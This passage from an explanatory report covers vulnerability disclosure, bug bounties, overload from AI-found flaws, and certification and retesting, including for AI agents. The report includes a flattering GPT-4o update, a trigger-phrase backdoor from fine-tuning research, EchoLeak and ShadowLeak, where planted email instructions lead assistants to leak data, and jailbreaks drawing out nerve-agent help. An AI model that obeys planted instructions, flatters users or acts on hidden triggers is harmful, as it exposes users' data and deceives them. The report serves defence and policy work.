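Suppose a researcher finds that anyone can read other people's messages on a mail server. The dates below are invented, but the steps are typical.

| Date | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 2 March | The researcher sends the vendor a description, the affected version and a harmless demonstration, and says she will publish on 31 May, after 90 days |
| 9 March | The vendor's engineers reproduce the flaw and reserve a CVE identifier for it |
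| April | They write a fix, look for the same mistake elsewhere in the program, and ask her to test the result |
| 12 May | The vendor releases the fix in its monthly update, with an advisory that credits her, and the CVE entry becomes public |
| The following weeks | The US National Vulnerability Database adds a severity score and a list of affected versions, and offices install the update |

Large vendors such as Microsoft, Apple and Google issue CVE identifiers for their own products. If a vendor ignores a report, the researcher can ask an independent issuer for an identifier and publish without the vendor's cooperation. This safeguard prevents a vendor from keeping a flaw out of the catalogue by refusing to acknowledge it. An issuer can later reject an entry that turns out to be invalid or a duplicate.

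CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a written or implied security policy. The definition doesn't require a coding mistake, so it covers the attack on the IBM 4758, where the card's software did what its designers intended. But there must be a security policy to violate. A mail server should keep strangers out of private mail even if no written policy says so, but it's much less clear which security policy a chatbot violates when it writes something offensive at a user's request.

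### What deadlines and bounties achieve

There is good evidence that publishing a flaw makes the vendor fix it faster. A 2010 paper by Arora and others, cited by Longpre and colleagues, used records from CERT/CC and the company SecurityFocus. It estimated that publication made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment.

Publishing a flaw can speed up the fix without necessarily making users safer, because attackers learn about the flaw too and many users install updates late. Mosk cites earlier research finding that attacks on a flaw could increase by several orders of magnitude after publication. Giving the vendor a deadline before publication brings some of the benefit without this risk, because the vendor can finish the fix first.

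Bug bounties also seem to work reasonably well. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) summarises earlier studies, which found that bounties bring in more reports, often at a lower cost than having the company's own staff find flaws. Part of the reason must be that a company pays only for valid findings, not for the time researchers spend on searches that find nothing. Researchers' main complaints are slow replies, disputes over severity and a lack of feedback.

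A company can't count on bounty hunters to keep looking at its product. Mosk collected the names of 18,650 people and teams credited with finding a flaw between January 2024 and March 2026. On average, each was credited in only about 6% of months. Researchers also switch targets when conditions change. In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a group of large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding flaws. Outside researchers who had worked only on those firms' code then reported 57% fewer flaws in it, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. The researchers probably expected the firms' own teams to find the easier flaws first. A month without bounty reports may therefore mean that researchers are busy elsewhere.

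### More reports than people can check

The first wave of AI-written vulnerability reports was mostly junk. curl, a free program for transferring data, runs on billions of devices but has a small team. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), an October talk by curl's lead developer, describes a typical example in which both the crash and the function said to cause it were made up. curl stopped paying bounties at the start of February 2026 to remove the incentive to send such reports.

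Junk reports to curl became rarer during the year, but the total number of reports kept rising. Stenberg now says many are technically correct but often wrong about whether a bug is also a security problem. Ending the bounty may have reduced the junk, but it's hard to tell by how much because AI models also got much better at finding flaws in the same months.

Each report still needs a person to check it, which at curl takes hours or days. The team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People* that it received about nine reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now gets as many as 70. Of just over 400 vulnerability reports in twelve months, 43 led to a CVE entry. If each message took one working day, 70 a month would occupy three or four engineers full-time, mostly on reports that don't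 lead to a CVE.

Many reports are also duplicates. In May, Linux creator Linus Torvalds called the kernel's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were finding the same flaws with the same tools. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) quotes his advice that anyone who finds a bug with AI should send a fix with the report.

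Companies that use AI to find software flaws can easily outpace the people who have to fix them. According to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*, Anthropic's public records in June listed 1,596 flaws reported to 281 open-source projects. Of those flaws, 97 (6%) had a fix, although some of the reports were probably only weeks old.

Large companies seem to have coped better. Mosk finds that the Glasswing firms more than doubled the number of flaws they published, compared with Chinese technology firms that had no access to the model, and took no longer to fix them. The number of flaws that attackers exploited didn't change. The share that attackers were already exploiting at publication fell by about 70%, which suggests that the firms found some flaws before attackers did. These results are encouraging, but they come from one working paper,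 Anthropic chose the firms, and the data don't show whether customers installed the fixes.

AI also creates reasons both to shorten and to lengthen disclosure deadlines. Free software projects usually develop fixes in public, so a change to the code can reveal a flaw before users have the new version. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn such clues into working attacks, which makes a period of secrecy less useful. The Atlantic Council article reports that Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, for about $2,000 each. Shorter deadlines would make sense against attackers this fast, but a volunteer with 70 unread reports needs more time.

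The CVE catalogue has grown as well. TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* cites an IBM executive's estimate of 66,000 new entries in 2026, four times as many as seven years earlier. A security team can't read that many, so it finds the few that matter to it using severity scores and lists of affected versions, which someone also has to produce.

Organisations have responded in several ways:

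- GitHub, which hosts software projects, now requires a working demonstration with each bounty report and asks researchers to confirm AI-assisted findings themselves.
- Google stopped accepting submissions to its bounty for free software on 1 October 2026 after a rise in invalid reports. It plans to reconsider in early 2027.
- GitHub and Microsoft ran a pilot in which they checked findings before sending them on. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, report that this reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six projects.
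- The US government launched Gold Eagle in July, a programme that is meant to create a clearing house for flaws in free software and critical infrastructure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*.

The GitHub and Microsoft pilot looks like the best example for AI companies to follow, because whoever runs the model is responsible for sorting its findings. Requiring a demonstration has a similar effect but may exclude some honest researchers who can recognise a flaw but not exploit it.

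### EchoLeak, an AI flaw that fits the old process

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's email and documents. Aim Security discovered that an attacker could send an email containing instructions for Copilot, which would then collect other company data and put it into a web request that the attacker could see. The user didn't have to click on anything.

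Microsoft issued the CVE identifier itself and scored the flaw at 9.3, while the National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft fixed the problem in its online service and knew of no attacks on customers.

The ordinary process worked because one company controlled the product and the flaw clearly violated a security policy. A vendor can also stop such a leak by, for instance, blocking the web request that carries the data out, but the product remains vulnerable to prompt injection. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw in which a hidden instruction put private data into a link that the user had to click. A researcher found the flaw in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July. EchoLeak used the same basic method but did not require a click.

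Disclosure is particularly important for online services because customers can see so little of what happens in them. In ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's research agent, the stolen data was sent from OpenAI's servers, so a customer's monitoring might not have recorded the theft. OpenAI received the report in June 2025 and fixed the flaw in early August. Customers usually can't check which version of a service they are using, and after a fix nobody outside the company can reproduce the flaw. A CVE entry may then be the only lasting public record that the product was vulnerable.

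### One jailbreak, several vendors

Now suppose the researcher finds a way to phrase requests that gets four companies' chatbots to explain how to make a nerve agent. She faces the same questions as with the mail server, but each is much harder to answer.

She may have to report the flaw many times, because the four companies use different forms and many other businesses have built products on their models. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that notifying a dozen organisations could take a day or more. If she tells only one company, the others may never hear about it. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. If one of the models is free to download, she can't notify everyone running it, because nobody has a list of them.

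*What counts as fixed?* The mail server is fixed when strangers can no longer read the messages. A chatbot may refuse her exact wording and still answer if she changes a few words. She and the companies could agree that she will test a fix by trying the same method with 300 new wordings. If none works, the 3/n rule from earlier puts the method's success rate below about 1%. That is a reasonable definition of a fix, but it applies only to the model version she tested.

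Deciding when to publish a security flaw is harder when several AI models share it than when several ordinary software products do. Vendors that share a faulty piece of ordinary software can usually all use one corrected version and release it on the same day. AI companies each have to retrain their own model or adjust their own filters. One might finish in a week and another might never succeed, and nobody can recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

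She probably couldn't get a CVE identifier for it either, for the same reason that jailbreaks hardly fit the CVSS.

### What AI companies accept and pay for

Piao and colleagues examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. About 40% paid bounties, 16% had a policy but didn't pay, and 36% had no public channel for reports. Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws. The table shows how often those companies' policies included or excluded some common types of AI flaws.

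| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

Companies accept reports of flaws that threaten customers' data or their own intellectual property much more readily than reports of flaws that affect the public. Their reasons aren't all self-serving. Google said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible, while OpenAI described some model problems as ones that "cannot be fixed directly". Paying a bounty for every jailbreak could also become very expensive, because skilled people can produce many of them. But Google's point about the user's own session fails when a jailbreak helps someone make a nerve agent, because the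 victims would be other people.

Paying only for universal jailbreaks avoids most of that expense. Anthropic and OpenAI have both done this in programmes for selected participants. The table shows the situation in 2025.

| Company | Security bounty | Jailbreaks | Highest advertised reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and the interfaces it offers programmers | Outside the security bounty, but selected people could earn rewards for universal jailbreaks in biology | $100,000 for an exceptional security flaw, $25,000 for a universal jailbreak |
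| Anthropic | Anthropic's products and systems | Selected people could earn rewards for universal jailbreaks | $25,000 for a universal jailbreak |
| Google | AI products, including theft of a model and three of the four types of prompt attack that it defines | No reward; harmful content goes to a separate channel | $30,000 for a flaw in an AI product |
| Microsoft | AI products, with a separate severity scale for AI flaws | No reward if only the attacker is affected | $30,000 for a flaw in Copilot |

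These terms change often. Piao and colleagues counted 205 changes to AI-related rules between 2018 and August 2025, and Microsoft made the most.

The confidentiality terms deserve as much attention as the rewards. In the comparison by Longpre and colleagues, the security programmes of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had some route to publication, while OpenAI's form for reporting harmful content had none. Microsoft expects researchers to wait for its fix before publishing. OpenAI's biology bounty required a nondisclosure agreement that covered the participants' prompts and findings. It's reasonable to keep instructions for weapons confidential, but if the same jailbreak works on a competitor's model, such an agreement could prevent the finder from warning the competitor. A better agreement would let the finder tell other affected developers and a coordinator such as CERT/CC.

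### A common report and a coordinator

CERT/CC's main lesson from AI is that many of the problems it first listed for coordinating disclosure in connected devices also apply to AI systems. One example is a weakness in a component that many products use. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny, a director at the institute that runs CERT/CC, says that people often report an AI flaw to one vendor without checking whether other products share it. A coordinator can compare products, issue CVE identifiers and warn everyone affected.

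A coordinator can't decide what an AI model was supposed to do, though. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, by Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, proposes a disclosure process that also covers flaws outside security. At the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference, organisers tested the idea with a document that stated a model's purpose and limits. Participants had to show with adequate statistics that the model departed from the document, and an independent panel settled disputes. The document gives testers something to check the model against, but a developer can reduce what counts as a flaw by promising less, as it can with a security target under the Common Criteria.

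In 2025 Longpre and others combined these ideas into a proposal for standard flaw reports, legal protection for researchers and shared coordination. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes one form the coordination could take, in which a central office tags each report and organisations subscribe to the tags that concern them. Meta, for instance, could receive every report tagged with the name of one of its models.

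Longpre and colleagues have since built a reporting system, FLARE-AI, after comparing 12 existing ways to report AI flaws. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and most identified the AI system only by the model's name. Developers said they also needed the version, the country, and whether the person had used a website, a programming interface or another company's product. FLARE-AI has six required fields and up to 30 in total. Users state whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could use it maliciously, and FLARE-AI then produces a report in a format that other organisations' software can read.

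When Zhu and colleagues released it in July 2026, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. There is no evidence yet that it leads to more reports or faster fixes. If it becomes popular, it could worsen the overload, since one click could send a mistaken report to dozens of companies. Someone would have to check reports before they are sent, as GitHub and Microsoft did in their pilot.

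The third part of the proposal, legal protection, matters because the same act can be research or a crime. A *safe harbour* is a company's promise not to take legal action against people who test its products in good faith and follow its rules. Piao and colleagues found safe harbours in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws but in only 18% of the others. The promise binds only the company that makes it, so a researcher who tests a jailbreak on chatbots from four companies needs four safe harbours. A safe harbour also can't make illegal material legal. If an image generator produces sexual images of children, even keeping a copy as evidence may be a crime, and only one of the 12 existing systems gave guidance on this. FLARE-AI directs people to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the material.

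### Publishing a flaw that nobody can fix

The usual argument for publishing the details of an attack depends on publication leading to a fix. If no fix exists, publication seems to help only attackers. The Glasswing results aren't evidence against this objection, because most of the flaws those firms published came with a fix.

But secrecy protects people only while attackers don't know about the flaw. Torvalds warned that a bug one person finds with AI has probably been found by someone else too, and criminals can use the same tools. Secrecy also leaves other vendors with no reason to check their own models, and users with no reason to be careful. *Securing AI*, a paper from the Georgetown research centre CSET, argues that disclosures about machine learning are aimed mainly at vendors and should do more to inform users. It also calls for more of them to include working attacks, since customers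 often adapt these systems to their own needs and may have no other way to tell whether theirs is vulnerable.

It makes sense to base how much to disclose on who could use the information to protect themselves. An office that learns its email agent follows hidden instructions can limit whom the agent may write to, even if no one can fix the model. The office needs to know about the weakness promptly, and a harmless demonstration would help it check its own setup. The public can't protect itself with the wording of a jailbreak that gets a model to help make nerve agents. A researcher who finds one should give the wording to all the affected developers and to a coordinator, and publish only that a method exists, which models it affects and how often it works.

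Outsiders then couldn't check her claims, so the coordinator would need to repeat the test to confirm them. The 90-day deadline would still be useful if it applied to the companies' responses instead of the method. On day 90 the coordinator could publish which companies had reduced the success rate and which hadn't replied. A buyer choosing between four chatbots could use that information without seeing the jailbreak.

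## Updates, retesting and the life of a certificate

When a vendor fixes a reported flaw, it creates a version of the product that no laboratory has tested. The certificate still covers only the old version, which has the flaw. A customer required to use certified products then has to choose between the certified version and the safer one.

### Ware's three certifications

In 1970 Ware's task force already expected military computers to change after testing. It proposed three kinds of certification, whose definitions Murdoch and colleagues quote:

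- *Design certification* establishes that the safeguards designed into a system work as intended and together give acceptable protection.
- *Installation certification* checks that those safeguards are present and working at a particular site, and that the site's staff and procedures support them.
- *Recertification* repeats some of the checks during the system's life.

The task force wanted systems recertified periodically and after a malfunction, repair or modification. It set no fixed interval because it expected the people in charge to adjust the timing as they gained confidence in the system. Staff would report every hardware or software change, however small, to the certifier, and the certifier or the site's security officer would decide whether it required new tests. The task force also counted a computer's automatic checks on itself, which might run every few milliseconds, as recertification.

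Later schemes mostly kept to design certification. Murdoch and colleagues put the Orange Book, FIPS 140 and the Common Criteria in this category. Visa and Mastercard run schemes that include some installation tests, but they don't publish the results. Certificates for PIN entry devices expire, though by then the vendor has probably stopped selling the device.

Cost must explain much of this. A laboratory can examine a design once for a million customers, but somebody has to visit each site to certify the installation there.

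### Certified or patched

Anderson complains in *Assurance and Sustainability* that the Common Criteria assume a vendor designs, builds and tests a product in one sequence, and so can't accommodate monthly security patches. He says the same of FIPS 140 and thinks only the payment industry's standards can handle updates.

The Common Criteria do have a procedure for changed products, called *assurance continuity*. The vendor describes the change and its effect on security. If the certification body agrees that the change is minor, it extends the certificate to the new version. A major change requires a new evaluation, which can reuse earlier results. The EUCC has similar rules and normally limits a certificate to five years. Anderson's criticism still seems fair for a product patched every month, because each patch creates more paperwork and the vendor may leave the certificate on an old version.

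In *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016, revised August 2026), NIST acknowledges that a patched cryptographic module has no validation, while the unpatched version keeps its own. NIST still strongly recommends patching first and then seeking a quick validation of the new version. But its rules treat data encrypted by an unvalidated module as unencrypted, so if a federal agency follows this advice, the data it encrypts with the patched module will officially count as unencrypted until the new certificate is issued.

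A vendor that changes a validated product doesn't always have to repeat the full validation. The May 2025 edition of NIST's *FIPS 140-3 CMVP Management Manual* lists twelve types of submission, ranging from a correction of the vendor's contact details to a full validation. One type is for fixes to published vulnerabilities, and NIST handles these submissions faster. If a vendor claims that a change doesn't affect security, the laboratory has to check the claim, identify the requirements the change affects and rerun the tests for them. It also has to confirm that nothing else changed, even by accident.

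The wait depends on a small number of reviewers. In slides from a testing laboratory, Lawlor (2025) counted 236 modules in process in September 2025, estimated that about 15 people worked on the programme, and reported only seven validations in August and September. NIST had already introduced interim certificates, which last two years instead of five and involve less checking by NIST, but Lawlor thought they had not shortened the wait much. The programme aimed to clear the queue by mid-2026.

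It missed that date but has since made real progress. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) lists 295 modules in process on 28 June, and NIST's *Modules In Process List* has 181 on 30 November. Of the 172 modules that NIST names, only 13 were waiting for a review to start. Nine had waited about a month or less, and the other four had waited since 2025, possibly because nobody had paid the fee that NIST requires before starting a review.

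A review can still take a long time once it starts. Archer (2026), in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*, announced that the company SafeLogic had submitted a module on 19 May. On 30 November, 195 days later, SafeLogic and the reviewers were still resolving comments. A vendor that patches monthly would have released six more versions in that time. This was a single module, and NIST's list doesn't show which entries are urgent fixes, so we can't tell from either how long a patch usually waits.

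NIST says that vendors, laboratories and its own programme no longer have enough people to handle the number and complexity of modules. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Kent, Fussell and colleagues) describes a project to automate more of the work. This should help with requirements that a program can check, such as whether a cipher produces the correct outputs, but a person will probably still have to judge whether a change affects security.

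### Assurance as a promise to patch

Anderson draws a more radical conclusion from these difficulties. He thinks assurance used to depend mainly on whether the vendor had built the product correctly, but increasingly depends on the vendor's commitment to maintain it: "For how long, and how diligently, will the system be patched?" He finds it quaint to trust a device because a laboratory tested it five years ago.

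Anderson's evidence includes infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's vein. He estimates that they kill thousands of people a year in Britain, often because a nurse presses the wrong button. The US regulator spends about half a day of engineering time on each device and reviews only the paperwork. Anderson concludes that regulators also have to watch what happens after a device goes on sale.

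A buyer can also check a vendor's patching record more easily than a product's security, since the dates of many flaws and fixes are public. But a vendor can patch quickly and still sell a badly designed product, so a good record can't replace the first test.

The European Union has now put much of this idea into law through its Cyber Resilience Act, which covers hardware and software that connects to a device or network. The Act's reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026 and most of its other duties from 11 December 2027, according to *Cyber Resilience Act*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* confirms that the reporting duties have begun.

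| Manufacturer's duty | Time limit | In force? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Handle vulnerabilities during a support period | At least five years, or the product's expected life if shorter | From December 2027 |
| Keep each security update available | Ten years, or until support ends if later | From December 2027 |
| Tell buyers when support ends | Month and year, at the time of purchase | From December 2027 |
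| Give early warning of an exploited vulnerability or severe incident | 24 hours after learning of it | Yes |
| Send a fuller notification | 72 hours after learning of it | Yes |
| Send a final report | 14 days after a fix or mitigation exists for a vulnerability; one month after the fuller notification for an incident | Yes |

Manufacturers have to report to a national response team and to ENISA through the website described in ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*. They also have to inform affected users. The reporting deadlines are separate from the deadlines researchers set for publishing a flaw, and start only when the manufacturer learns that someone is exploiting the flaw or that a severe incident has occurred.

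The Act gives a manufacturer 14 days to file the final report on a vulnerability once there is a fix or a mitigation. The manufacturer of an AI product might argue that the 14 days never start for prompt injection, because nobody can fully fix it. But limiting an email agent to approved addresses would surely count as a mitigation.

The Act lets a manufacturer stop fixing old versions of its software if users can move to the latest one free and without paying to change their other equipment. That is sensible for most software, but the latest version of an AI product may contain a different model, so a customer who wants a security fix may have to accept new behaviour with it. A recital in the Act (as published by Springlex, 2024) calls for a new compliance check after a substantial modification that may affect compliance. Developers and regulators will probably disagree about which model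 updates qualify.

### Changes without a new name

Anderson shows two infusion pumps, both named BodyGuard 545. The key that increases the dose is 2 on one pump and 5 on the other. According to Anderson, vendors commonly sell different devices as the same product to save on compliance costs.

An AI product can change just as much under one name, and far more often. For the office's email agent, any of these can alter what it does:

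- *The model's weights*, another name for its parameters, which the developer changes by training it further.
- *The system prompt*, the standing instructions that the developer or operator gives the model.
- *Filters* that screen what goes into the model or comes out.
- *Tools and permissions*, such as the ability to open web pages or send mail.
- *Retrieved data*, meaning the messages, documents and saved notes that the agent reads while it works.

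The last of these changes whenever an email arrives, so no certificate could cover one fixed state of the whole system.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, under the same name. The new version flattered users and encouraged some of their bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that its standard tests and a trial with users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model seemed slightly off, but no test in the release process measured flattery. OpenAI thought that a new training signal, based partly on users' ratings, had weakened the one that kept flattery in check. It promised to block future releases over concerns like the testers', even when test results were good.

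In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the assistant didn't mention to the user. The new model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. No attacker was involved, but further training could remove a security property in the same way, and the loss could go unnoticed without a retest. In another version, the bad answers appeared only when the question contained a trigger phrase, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have seen a normal model.

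Those training examples were deliberately bad, and few companies would use them. But Qi, Zeng and colleagues had earlier found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that even ordinary, harmless training data could weaken a model's refusals, though less than harmful data did. Updates can also improve security. In the tests by Kurakin and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted attacks much better than Gemini 3.6 Flash. A customer can't tell whether an update has improved or weakened security without testing it.

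### A retesting rule for the email agent

The office's email agent, limited to approved addresses, can serve as an example. A *full test* means that skilled people attack it again and design new attacks for the new version. A *regression test* repeats stored attacks and ordinary checks to see whether a change has broken something that used to work. A reasonable rule might be:

| Change | Response | Reason |
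| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer replaces or retrains the model | Full test | Earlier results on its resistance may no longer hold |
| The agent gets a new tool or a wider permission | Full test | A successful attack can do more damage |
| The agent starts to read web pages | Full test | Many more people can send it hidden instructions |
| Someone edits the system prompt or a filter | Regression test | Stored attacks will often reveal a safeguard that stopped working |
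| The vendor patches the mail software | Regression test | The block on unapproved addresses may have failed |
| A user approves another address | Monitoring | The risk grows slightly, and the change is easy to log |
| New mail and documents arrive | Monitoring | They change too often to test |

A worse result in a regression test should lead to a full test. Monitoring should include regular checks and alerts as well as logs. For example, the office could send the agent a harmless message with a hidden instruction every week and alert someone whenever the agent tries to write to an unapproved address.

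The rule treats a new model more strictly than a software patch because engineers can often work out which functions a patch affects. FIPS laboratories use this information to choose which tests to rerun. Nobody can list all the behaviors that retraining a model affects, as the experiment with insecure code showed.

Regression tests also need enough attempts. Suppose attacks succeed 1% of the time against the old version and 3% against the new one. The office needs about 770 independent attempts on each version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 1% to 10% takes only about 100 attempts on each. The office should compare each new version with the last one that had a full test instead of with last month's. A monthly rise of one percentage point is too small to notice, but it would take the success rate from 1%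 to 13% in a year. A full test every year would also catch some of what the stored attacks miss.

Somebody has to decide which row of the table a change belongs in, and the vendor has a reason to choose the cheapest. Anderson's account of the Boeing 737 Max shows the danger. Boeing wanted larger engines without a redesign so extensive that regulators would treat the result as a new aircraft. The engines made the plane harder to control at high speeds, so Boeing added software to compensate. The software relied on a single sensor, Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual, and 346 people died in two crashes.

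Ware's solution, to report every change and let the certifier judge, would suit AI agents. The office's contract could require the vendor to report every change and keep the old version running for a few weeks while someone tests the new one. An urgent fix to the mail software should go in at once, with the regression test afterwards, much as NIST advises for cryptography. If the urgent fix is a new model, the office could let the agent draft replies but not send them until the full test is finished.

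### When only the attacks change

All these triggers depend on a change to the product, but a certificate can also become misleading while the product stays the same. Murdoch and colleagues recommend recertification when criminals gain a new capability. Tests by Kurakin and colleagues show why, because the same Gemini model resisted a stronger AI attacker far less often than a weaker one.

The office should therefore also order a full test when someone publishes a new type of attack that could work on its agent, or when a much stronger attacking model becomes available. Repeating the stored attacks would show only whether the agent still resists older methods.

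A certificate for an agent should state which attackers the testers used and when. It should also expire after a fixed period, perhaps a year, so that it lapses even if the laboratory is reluctant to withdraw it.
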